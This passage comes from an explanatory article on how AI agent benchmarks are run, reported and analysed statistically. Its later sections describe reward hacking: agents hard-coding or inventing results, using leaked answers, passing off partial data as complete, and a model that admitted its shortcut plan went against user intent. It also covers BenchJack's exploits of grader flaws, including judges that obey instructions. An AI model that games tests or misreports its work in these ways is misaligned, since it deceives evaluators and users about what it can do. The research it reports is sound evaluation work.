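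Leaving out eight of 812 tasks would have changed STeP's score of 35.8% by less than a percentage point. The rate limit may have mattered more, but Kapoor and colleagues don't estimate its effect. It is a good example of a hidden assumption, because evaluators normally expect task order to make no difference. Kapoor and colleagues think benchmark developers are more responsible than agent developers for fixing these problems.

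### What HAL's harness fixes and what it can't

HAL's evaluation harness addresses these problems with shared software. A scaffold's developer only has to write a small Python function that receives a task and returns the agent's response. The harness runs the agent in a Docker container or on a separate rented machine. It keeps the benchmark's software apart from the agent's, so the two can use different versions of the same library. It also automatically logs the tokens and cost of each task. Another component translates requests into each provider's format, so evaluators can change models without rewriting the scaffold.

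This deals with the first two causes, because every agent gets the same tasks and the same grader. Isolated machines also keep agents from interfering with each other's files, but they can't control what happens on live websites. Running agents is still expensive, and 47 of the 49 entries on HAL's CORE-Bench page come from a single run. Shared software prevents many separate mistakes, but a bug in it can affect every result. In the HAL paper, Kapoor and colleagues report that they found and helped fix critical bugs in the logging tool they used.

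The harness also can't verify which model is answering. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without changing its name or telling users. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, could by default supply versions of a model whose weights had been rounded differently, all under the same name. Rounding saves memory but can make a model less accurate. An evaluator who records the date and provider can at least narrow down when a change might have happened. Keeping a copy of the weights avoids the problem, but this is only possible with open models, so outsiders testing a closed model have to trust the provider.

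Providers also change their APIs. OpenAI removed one setting for o3 and o4-mini, which broke several scaffolds until HAL's team repaired them. A harness like this needs constant maintenance to keep running the same test.

The HAL team has since paused adding new models. The only reason it gives on Princeton University's *HAL* website is that it is now focusing on measuring the reliability of agents, including how consistently and safely they behave. The team had already said after the CORE-Bench result that it was reconsidering its use of standard scaffolds, but it doesn't link the pause to this on the website. HAL's records are still useful for studying how evaluations work, but the leaderboard is out of date as a guide to the best current agents because its top entries all use models from 2025.

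### How much evaluators disclose

After their afternoon with the two conflicting reports, Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined how much twelve well-known benchmark papers disclose about their evaluations. Eight of the papers introduced agent benchmarks, and four introduced older tests in which a model simply produces an answer. One auditor read each paper and its public code and gave zero, half or full marks in up to five areas. The average marks were:

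| Area | Agent papers | Older tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers met the audit's standard for reporting the cost of running the models, and none fully identified the environment. Some named a Docker image, the package from which a container starts, but the image's owner can replace its contents without changing the name. A digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents, would reveal any such change.

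The extra area for scaffolds raises the agent papers' average, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers it. Without that area the average would be 0.36, so the gap must come from the other areas. Part of the gap in cost comes from inconsistent marking. One of the older tests got full marks for reporting the computation used in training, while the SWE-bench paper also reported it and got zero. The text and the table also give different values for one of the marks for AgentBench, another benchmark.

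The researchers call their audit a pilot and say that a second auditor could reasonably change several marks. The audit measures what papers disclose, which may differ from how carefully the work was done. It covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not later results on them. The complete lack of marks for cost is harder to dismiss than the averages. The only agent paper that came close to earning one gave the number of calls to the model, but not the tokens, time or dollars used.

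Batzner and colleagues found similar gaps in a much larger collection, which covers more than 22,000 models and 2,200 benchmarks. In 98% of the results, the record doesn't identify the platform that ran the model. Their project, *Every Eval Ever*, offers a common format for evaluation records, with five parts:

- where the result came from, and whether the model's developer, an outsider or the contributor ran the evaluation
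- which model it was and how the evaluator accessed it
- the settings, such as temperature and number of samples
- the scores, what they measure and how uncertain they are
- optionally, the result and log of each task.

Software automatically converts results from several existing formats into the project's own format, which accepts incomplete records because most existing results would otherwise be unusable. The format also keeps conflicting scores side by side, which helps people notice disagreements but doesn't always let them find the cause. The project depends on volunteers and on developers who are willing to share their settings.

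### What one leaderboard entry should disclose

The following entry is invented. It combines the areas from the audit with the *Every Eval Ever* format, Anthropic's advice on resources and the token counts that Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | University group, independent of the model's developer |
| Benchmark | SWE-bench Verified, release 1.0, all 500 tasks |
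| Grader | Official tests, version 4.1; no partial credit |
| Model | Model M, version of 1 September 2026, through its developer's API |
| Dates of the runs | 14 and 15 September 2026 |
| Model settings | Temperature 1.0, high reasoning effort, up to 32,000 tokens per reply |
| Scaffold | mini-SWE-agent, version 2.0, command line only, full prompt attached |
| Limits per task | 5 million tokens, 150 turns, 2 hours |
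| Attempts and feedback | One run per task, no feedback from the hidden tests |
| Environment | Digest attached for each container, no internet access |
| Memory | 4 GB guaranteed, shutdown above 12 GB |
| Result | 371 of 500 tasks (74.2%) |
| Failures | 84 wrong patches, 21 limits reached, 11 without a patch, 5 refusals, 8 infrastructure errors |
| Tokens | 120 million new, 480 million cached, 9 million written |
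| Prices per million tokens | $2 new, $0.20 cached, $10 written |
| Cost | $426 in total, $0.85 per attempt, $1.15 per completed task |
| Average time | 11 minutes per task |
| Result in a second scaffold | 358 of 500 tasks (71.6%) |
| Records | Result and encrypted log for every task |

Most of these details already exist when a run ends, so the harness can record them automatically. The main extra expense is the second scaffold, which roughly doubles the cost. It is also the only item in the table that tests whether the result holds under a different set-up.

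A reader can use the entry to check the evaluator's choices. For example, the evaluator counted the eight infrastructure errors as failures, and excluding those tasks would make the score 371 out of 492, or 75.4%. The entry also shows that Model M's score fell below 73% when the scaffold changed, which is a reason not to call it better than a rival model that scored, say, 73% in some other scaffold.

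## How chance and selection affect rankings

Even when an evaluator discloses every setting, an agent's score depends partly on luck. The agent might have solved a few more tasks on another run, and the benchmark's designers might have chosen tasks that suited it better or worse. When many agents score within a few points of each other, which one ranks first also depends partly on luck.

### The margin of error of a score

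Suppose an agent would solve a proportion *p* of all tasks of a certain kind, and a benchmark contains *n* of them, picked at random. The score typically misses *p* by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, so evaluators often report that range around a score as its 95% interval. At *p* = 0.7, the standard error with 500 tasks is 2.0 percentage points, which gives an interval of about 4 points either way. With 50 tasks, the standard error is 6.5 points and the interval is about 13 points either way. Halving the interval takes four times as many tasks, so narrowing it to one point either way would take about 8,000.

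The formula is unreliable when an agent's success rate is near 0% or 100%. An agent that solves all 50 tasks gets a standard error of zero, though it may well fail other tasks. A common rule of thumb is that an agent with no failures in *n* tasks could have a true failure rate as high as 3/*n*, which is 6% here.

### Luck with tasks and luck with runs

This margin combines two kinds of luck. One comes from which tasks are in the benchmark, and the other from how the agent happens to perform on each of them. Let *V* be the variance of the agent's success rate from task to task, *W* the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the individual tasks, and *K* the number of runs per task. Then

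standard error = √((V + W ÷ K) ÷ n).

Suppose an agent always solves 60% of tasks, never solves another 20%, and solves the remaining 20% half the time. It scores 70% on average, with *V* = 0.16 and *W* = 0.05. On 500 tasks, its standard errors in percentage points are:

| Runs per task | Luck with runs only | Luck with tasks and runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.8 |

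The middle column is for someone who reruns the same 500 tasks to check a published score. Bjarnason and colleagues found this kind of variation between runs on SWE-bench Verified. The last column is for a buyer who wants to know how the agent would do on other bug reports. There, five times the spending barely narrows the interval. More tasks would help this buyer much more than more runs.

Even the figures in the last column are optimistic, because benchmark designers usually choose tasks that are available and easy to grade rather than sampling at random from the work people care about. Extra runs don't correct for this.

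### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose agent A scores 73% and agent B scores 70% on the same 500 tasks. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives *z* = 1.05. This is below 1.96, the conventional threshold for statistical significance, so the difference looks like it could easily be due to chance.

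But the results aren't independent, since a task that is hard for one agent is usually hard for the other. A better method looks at the paired task difference, which Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, defines as A's result minus B's on each task. It is 1 if only A solves the task, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both get the same result. Suppose the agents differ on 65 tasks, of which A alone solves 40 and B alone solves 25. The other 435 tasks give no information about which agent is better. If the agents were equally good, each of the 65 would be like a coin toss, and

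z = (40 − 25) ÷ √(40 + 25) = 1.86.

The evidence for A is now much stronger, though still just short of the usual threshold. This calculation requires results for each task, which is one reason to publish them.

Sometimes the total scores are enough to show that a lead is too small. In the Vals AI ranking, Claude Opus 5 led the DeepSeek model by three tasks. The evidence for Opus would be strongest if it had solved every task DeepSeek solved and three more. But if the two agents were equally good, three tasks that only one of them solved would all go to the same agent a quarter of the time by chance. The two scores therefore can't establish which agent is better, whichever tasks each one failed.

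Repeating each task several times improves a comparison between two agents more than it improves a single agent's score. When both agents face the same tasks, chance differences from the choice of tasks largely cancel out, and much of the remaining noise comes from variation between runs. Two runs of the agent in the table above would differ on about 50 of the 500 tasks. Averaging several runs per task before comparing the agents removes much of this variation.

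### Related tasks and rare tasks

The standard error formula assumes that success on one task reveals nothing about success on the next. Tasks from the same software project may share a style of code or a library that the agent handles badly, so its results on them tend to rise and fall together. If the tasks come in equal groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, the variance grows by a factor of

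1 + (m − 1) × r.

If the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified were evenly divided among its twelve projects, each project would have about 42. A correlation of only 0.05 between results on tasks from the same project would then triple the variance of an agent's score, and the confidence interval around a score of 70% would widen from ±4 points to ±7. The wider interval matters for predicting performance on other projects, but it matters for comparing two agents only if one agent's advantage is concentrated in certain projects.

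An estimate can also depend on a small part of the benchmark. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, including some long enough for the model to fail often, but it has few that long. With ten such tasks, a 50% success rate would be uncertain by about 31 percentage points either way.

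The top of METR's interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon is 6.5 times the bottom. If time horizons double about every three months, as Redwood Research found, the interval spans about eight months of progress. The estimate is precise enough to show that Mythos Preview is far ahead of a model with a two-hour horizon, but not to distinguish it from one with a horizon of 12 or 30 hours.

### Why the best of many entries looks better than it is

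Suppose ten equally good entries, each with a true success rate of 70%, are scored on 500 tasks with independent random errors. The highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, or about 3 points. With 50 entries the excess is 4.6 points, and with ten entries on a 50-task benchmark it is 10 points. This happens even if nobody does anything wrong. The top entry on a crowded leaderboard is more likely to have been lucky than unlucky, so its score will tend to fall when someone repeats the test.

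The effect is smaller if the entries are near-copies that solve mostly the same tasks. If ten copies of the agent described above were tested on the same 500 tasks, their scores would differ only because of random variation between runs, and the best would score about 1.5 points above the average.

If the entries differ in ability, picking the highest score also finds better agents, so part of the gain is real. That part grows as the true differences get larger relative to the noise. If the two are equally large, about half of the winner's lead over the average entry will remain on a retest. A developer can measure the real part by testing the chosen version again, preferably on new tasks, and reporting only the second score.

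### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. A chatbot that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

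In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on two million of these contests and 243 models. Researchers at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard, led the study. They found that some developers tested many versions privately and published a score for only one. Between January and March 2025, Google tested ten private versions in the Arena, and Meta tested 27 shortly before releasing Llama 4. Meta tested another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers saw no private tests by academic groups.

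They also submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to the Arena without telling its operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the intervals around the two identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it is consistent with the researchers' point that a developer can submit the same model twice and keep the luckier result. Overlap is also a poor test of whether two models differ. The intervals of the two larger versions overlap too, but if they are 95% intervals, the 38-point gap between them is about 2.2 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce.

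The two sides disagree most about how much a developer can gain by testing multiple versions. One passage in Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objects that these figures depend on how much the versions differ, and that the researchers chose that amount arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

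By a rough calculation, the intervals from Cohere's experiment imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of ten equally good versions would look about 17 points too strong by luck alone. That is much closer to Arena's figure than to 100 points. A gain near 100 points would require large real differences between versions, and Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

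A small advantage still matters when several models are within 17 points of each other. The programmer Simon Willison also argued that Arena's first response avoided the main issue, that developers have an incentive to submit dozens of models and the public never sees the scores of the rejected ones. Those scores would show how consistently a developer produces good models.

Arena denies favouring anyone, and says that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows. Singh and colleagues want it to publish every score permanently and to limit private tests, for instance to three versions at a time. Arena instead planned that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

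New votes gradually remove the effect of luck. If a developer chose a version based on 3,000 votes and it then received another 3,000, the initial luck would count for about half as much. A fixed agent benchmark has no such correction. If a developer runs an agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified and submits the best result, the lucky score stays on the leaderboard until someone else reruns the agent.

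### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average over several runs also hides whether an agent succeeds reliably. Pass@k counts a single success as enough, which suits a user who can recognise a good result and discard the rest. A company that lets an agent handle refunds needs every customer's request to go right. For this purpose, evaluators use pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs succeed. With independent runs and the same success rate *p* on each,

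pass^k = p^k.

An agent with a *p* = 0.9 chance of success on each run completes all eight runs only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), while its pass@8, the chance that at least one of the eight succeeds, is practically 100%.

To estimate pass^k for a task from *N* runs with *C* successes, an evaluator can count groups of runs, as with pass@k:

pass^k = (groups of k drawn from the C successes) ÷ (groups of k drawn from all N runs).

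If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so pass^3 is 47%. Cubing the observed success rate gives 51%, and this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

Two agents with 90% accuracy can have very different values of pass^8, the average chance of solving a task in all eight of eight attempts. It is 43% for an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task, but 90% for an agent that always solves nine tenths of the tasks and never solves the rest. The second agent is much easier to use, because its owner can learn which tasks to give to a person.

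### Whether agents have become more consistent

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents had become more dependable as they became more accurate. They released a first version in February 2026 and later added newer models. The final study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

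Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. If *p* is the share of those five runs that succeeded, then

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.

A task scores 1 for consistency if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four runs have the same result, and 0.04 if only three do. In the first version of the study, a mistake in the formula gave a zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree, which made agents look less consistent than they were. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the team corrected it.

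Consistency also covered whether the agent took similar steps and used similar resources each time. The researchers measured two other aspects of reliability:

- **Robustness** is how well accuracy holds up when the researchers reword the instructions, change data formats or make tools fail at random.
- **Predictability** is how well the agent's own confidence, which it rates from 0 to 100 after each task, matches its results.

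They averaged these with consistency to get an overall reliability score. They kept safety separate, because averaging could hide a rare but disastrous action.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy. It rose moderately on tau-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the corrected results for each agent, which show a more complicated pattern for outcome consistency:

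| Accuracy | Number of agents | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1 | 0.80 |
| 28% | 2 | 0.69 to 0.70 |
| 44% to 53% | 5 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| 62% to 71% | 3 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| 75% to 80% | 4 | 0.81 to 0.87 |

Consistency hardly changed as accuracy rose from 28% to 71%, but was higher for the four most accurate agents. The weakest agent was nearly as consistent as those four because it reliably failed. On tau-bench, Claude 3 Haiku had an accuracy of 20.5% and a consistency of 0.76, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* results page. GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 60.3% and a consistency of 0.80, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page.

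Part of this pattern follows from the formula. An agent that fails almost every task has to be consistent, while one with 50% accuracy can be anything from perfectly consistent to completely erratic. Slow growth in consistency between weak and middling agents is therefore less of a concern than it looks. At a consistency score of 0.55, two runs of the same agent on the same task had different outcomes 28% of the time. At 0.87 they did so 8% of the time, which could still be a problem for an airline.

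The comparison between overall reliability and accuracy is also less clear than a graph suggests, because reliability starts much closer to its maximum. The least reliable agent scored 0.69 for reliability and 17% for accuracy, while the most reliable scored 0.87 and 75%. The most reliable agent's shortfall from a perfect score was 58% smaller for reliability and 70% smaller for accuracy. By this measure, overall reliability lags accuracy only slightly. The evidence of a lag is stronger for outcome consistency, where the shortfall was only 15% smaller.

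Agents handled tool failures well, but some still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Their confidence came closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they didn't get better at telling which tasks they had failed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but they argue that reliability still needs a separate measure because current agents are far from perfect and developers keep designing harder tests. Their own measurements are imprecise. With 26 tasks, an accuracy of 60% is uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way, even after five runs. They also used one scaffold per benchmark and set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look more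 consistent than they would be in normal use.

### Cheaper ways to evaluate agents

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites prices of $715 to $935 for one pass of a leading model over SWE-bench Verified, so five passes would cost roughly $3,600 to $4,700. Researchers have tried to reduce this cost by running fewer tasks or stopping runs early.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. Tasks that almost all or almost no agents solve rarely help to separate two agents. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The ranking on the remaining tasks had an average correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking, and 0.87 in the worst case, where 1 means the same order. Random subsets of the same size did worse and were much less predictable, with correlations as low as 0.54.

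The reduced sets preserve rankings better than scores. Ndzomga used them to predict each agent's score on the full benchmark. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predictions explained 90% of the variation between agents when a new agent resembled earlier ones, but only 65% when it used a scaffold missing from the earlier data. In that harder test, the reduced sets still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Ndzomga therefore recommends publishing rankings from a reduced set, but not scores.

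The method first needs full results from at least five to ten agents, and the chosen tasks become too easy as agents improve. It also failed on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark where only four of the 65 tasks were in the middle range.

Getting 90% of pairs right may not be enough, because the pairs in the wrong order are likely to be the close ones that people argue about. Huang tested this more directly by taking completed benchmarks and revealing the results a few tasks at a time. A partial run counted as sufficient if it met three conditions:

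- It contradicted the full benchmark in no more than 5% of cases where A was better, and no more than 5% where A was not.
- It almost always included enough tasks from each group, such as each software project, before reaching a conclusion.
- It left no more than a quarter of comparisons undecided.

The share of tasks needed was 15% for AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, 25% for tau-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough. These figures apply when any lead counts, even a single task. SWE-bench Lite needed fewer tasks when Huang counted only leads of more than 5 or 10 points. Chance can easily produce a one-task lead on the full benchmark, so it makes little sense to pay for hundreds of tasks to reproduce it.

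EarlyEval, a system by Shi and colleagues, keeps all the tasks but stops a run once its outcome seems clear. In one example, an agent made the correct one-line repair at step 23 and then spent another 22 steps testing it. EarlyEval uses two small models trained on the logs of other agents, one to predict success and one to predict failure. After each step, the models estimate the outcome from signs such as repeated actions, error messages and, where available, overlap with the known solution. If either model's confidence is high enough, the system stops the run and records the predicted result as the score.

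On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs, and 95% of its predictions were correct. It saved 26% of the steps and about 30% of the tokens, and changed agents' scores by an average of 1.1 points. Only three of the 16 agents changed rank, each by one place. On two other benchmarks, it saved 13% to 25% of the steps and changed scores by up to about two points on average.

Those savings suit a developer who tests dozens of versions and needs a quick indication of which are promising, but they are less useful for making a score more precise. With a 30% saving, the budget for one run covers about 1.4. For the agent in the earlier example, that would reduce the standard error from chance variation between runs from 1.0 point to 0.85, a reduction smaller than the error the predictions add. The predictions could also be systematically wrong about a new agent that works differently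 from its predecessors, such as one that often recovers after a long series of failed attempts.

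## How agents score without doing the task

Repeated runs make an agent's score more precise, but they don't show how the agent earned it. Most graders check only the final result, so an agent can sometimes score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. Researchers often call this reward hacking. The term comes from training AI models, where a model that happens to find an easy way to get a high reward learns to use it again.

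### Four kinds of shortcut

An agent may find the answer instead of working it out. Many benchmarks are public, so an agent with a web browser can come across the answer key. An agent that repairs software may find the human fix in the project's history. The benchmark's designers are responsible if they leave the answer within reach, and the scaffold's developer is responsible if the scaffold puts the answer in the prompt. The model is at fault only if it uses an answer it was told not to look for, or one that is plainly part of the test. The score is inflated whether the agent looked for the answer or found it by accident.

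Guessing from patterns takes even less effort. If the task is to identify which of two methods used more energy in an experiment, an agent can name the one that usually does. This is mainly a weakness of the benchmark, because a wrong guess often scores no lower than an admission of failure. A guess is dishonest only if the agent presents it as something it looked up or calculated.

An agent can also write code that passes the tests without fixing the bug. For the SymPy bug described at the start, it could return the right expression for the one example in the bug report and leave the fault in place. If the tests tried only that example, the code would pass, and the benchmark's designers would share responsibility with the agent. A real but incomplete attempt at a repair would pass the same tests and raise the score by the same amount, but only the hard-coded answer is a reason to distrust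 the agent.

Finally, an agent can interfere with the grader by changing the tests, the software that runs them or the record of the result. Designers make this possible when they give the agent access to any of these. Such interference is hard to do by accident, so intent matters most here. The company that trained the model is also partly responsible, since rewarding the model for passing tests, regardless of how it passes them, can reinforce any of the shortcuts in this section.

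### Shortcuts in HAL's logs

Kapoor and colleagues searched 2,184 logs from four of HAL's benchmarks for shortcuts. They used Docent, a tool in which a language model reads each log and flags it if it matches a written description. Their descriptions, which they gave to GPT-5, covered six kinds of event: violated instructions, failed tool calls, corrected mistakes, checks of a result, obstacles in the environment, and shortcuts. The shortcuts GPT-5 looked for were leaked answers, forbidden tools, tricks that work only on a particular benchmark, and manipulation of the grader.

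The researchers then read some of the flagged logs to see how many GPT-5 had flagged correctly. On AssistantBench, a set of questions that require web research, 87% of 49 flags for breaking instructions were correct. On tau-bench, 94% of 36 such flags were correct, and on CORE-Bench, all 31 flags for checking a result were correct. These checks didn't cover flags for shortcuts. The researchers also didn't read the unflagged logs, so the checks don't measure how many cases GPT-5 missed.

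On AssistantBench, the search found eight cases in which an agent came across the published answer, either in a research paper or in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried on without the answer in one case and GPT-4.1 decided not to use it in another, so the eight cases shouldn't be counted as eight false scores.

Guessing also raised some agents' accuracy on AssistantBench. o4-mini answered from general knowledge when a review site blocked it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed ten years of snowfall data, found data for only some of those years, and reported the result as if it covered all ten. The benchmark instructs agents not to guess, which can put agents that comply at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes gave no answer after finding the right information, because it was uncertain whether the information was sufficient.

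On CORE-Bench, where agents are supposed to rerun the code behind a research paper, DeepSeek V3 ran into errors and edited the code to insert made-up results. Agents on SciCode, the scientific programming benchmark, also wrote plausible values directly into their programs to get past the tests. When GPT-5 couldn't run the code on CORE-Bench, it calculated the values from the data by a different method. This is harder to classify, because it takes skill but isn't the reproduction the task asked for. Kapoor and colleagues report several cases of hard-coded results without giving a rate, so it isn't possible to say how much they raised scores.

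The most damaging discovery was that test tasks had leaked into the prompts for tau-bench. The team had used a scaffold from the benchmark's official code, which shows the model a few worked examples before each task. When they analysed the logs, they found that the file of examples contained real tasks from the test, which they could not have learned from the accuracy figures alone. The models had only read their prompts, but the results were meaningless, and the team discarded them after spending about $1,000 on the runs.

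### BenchJack

Logs show which shortcuts agents took, but not which others were available. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) presents BenchJack, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that looks for available shortcuts by directing a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent maps how the benchmark runs and grades its tasks, searches for known classes of flaw, then builds an exploit and runs it to see what score it gets. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions that a model would have during a normal evaluation.

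The researchers derived eight classes of flaw from earlier incidents:

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading |
| Answers within reach | The agent can get at the reference answers |
| Running the agent's code | The grader executes material that the agent supplied |
| Persuadable judge | A language model does the grading and may obey instructions in the answer |
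| Loose matching | The grader accepts answers that merely contain the expected words |
| Gaps in the logic | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Misplaced trust | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require |

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, WebArena and OSWorld, and it reported 219 flaws. On nine of the ten, its exploits got near-perfect scores without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are quite different from one another. The exploit worked on less than 90% of them.

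The number of flaws matters less than how many tasks each one affects. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and a single flaw that affects the whole benchmark is enough for a perfect score. Poor isolation or misplaced trust was a major flaw in six of the ten benchmarks. Either one lets an agent score on every task with the same trick, without reading the questions.

The team also had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked again. Only four of the repairs cut the exploitable share of tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. On the four more securely designed benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), the researchers alternated attacks and repairs for three rounds. The exploitable share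 fell from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

These four benchmarks had responded best to the first repair, so the result is weak evidence about the others. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers need to rebuild any benchmark that runs the agent and the grader in the same process. A share of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit, and a stronger attacker might find one.

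None of this shows that published scores came from such exploits. Wang and colleagues told an agent to break the benchmarks, whereas an agent on a leaderboard is told to do the tasks and may never try anything else. The paper does cite one published score that was partly false, the 81.4% that IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' history. If it would have failed all of those tasks without copying, its real score was about 61%.

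### How often models take shortcuts

Wang and colleagues also write that two models, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took shortcuts in more than 30% of METR's evaluation runs. The original source, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), reports a rate of 0.7% for o3 on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and a rate more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks. The 30% figure presumably comes from RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually took a shortcut in every run.

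METR suggests that o3 did this more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring function there, which made the function easier to bypass and may have put the idea of doing so into the model's context. RE-Bench's tasks may also have been harder, and the scaffold was different.

Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain all of these cases. After o3 planned one of its shortcuts, METR asked it ten times whether the plan was in line with the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On other tasks, it reliably answered yes. METR also added instructions to one task on which o3 planned a shortcut in 80% of 20 runs. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the rate was still 80% when the prompt asked o3 not to cheat, and 95% when it asked for methods that the designer had probably intended. With so few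 runs, the increase could be chance, but the instructions didn't solve the problem.

People had a financial incentive to do well on the same METR tasks, but METR knows of only one who took a comparable shortcut. METR also says that people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and that a few did.

More recent figures are higher, but they measure different things. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people over eight hours. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted shortcuts in about 80% of its runs on an early version of MirrorCode, where agents recreate a program without seeing its source code. He also cites a study by the coding company Cursor, which used a language model to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The model classified 63% of the successful runs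 as having retrieved a known solution.

These numbers can't be read as a trend over time because METR's MirrorCode figure includes failed attempts, while Cursor's counts only successes. Retrieving a known solution is also sometimes legitimate. A programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug should normally use it, even though doing so ruins the task as a test of repairing software.

The share of successes that come from shortcuts also depends on how often the agent succeeds honestly. If 5 of 1,000 runs succeed through shortcuts and another 500 succeed honestly, shortcuts account for 1% of successes. On harder tasks with only 25 honest successes, the same five shortcuts account for 17%. The high rate on long tasks may therefore be partly due to fewer honest successes, even if models are no more inclined to cheat on them.

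Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero, Cursor and the ImpossibleBench benchmark both found that they generally do, but Cursor found an exception among OpenAI's GPT models and ImpossibleBench found one among Claude models. Another benchmark, SpecBench, found that more capable models cheated less. A more capable model has less need of a shortcut on a given task, but it can find shortcuts that a weaker one would miss, so there may be no general rule.

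### Three time horizons for one model

Shortcuts can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had, for example, extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon under three rules:

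| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs. If time horizons double every three months, that gap equals almost 14 months of progress.

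The following example shows how the three rules work. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly, and cheats its way to a pass on four. In general, with *h* honest successes, *f* honest failures and *c* runs with cheating, the success rates are

cheating as failure = h ÷ (h + f + c) = 30%

cheating discarded = h ÷ (h + f) = 50%

cheating as success = (h + c) ÷ (h + f + c) = 70%.

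The model's success rate at this task length is below, at or above the 50% that defines the time horizon, depending on the rule.

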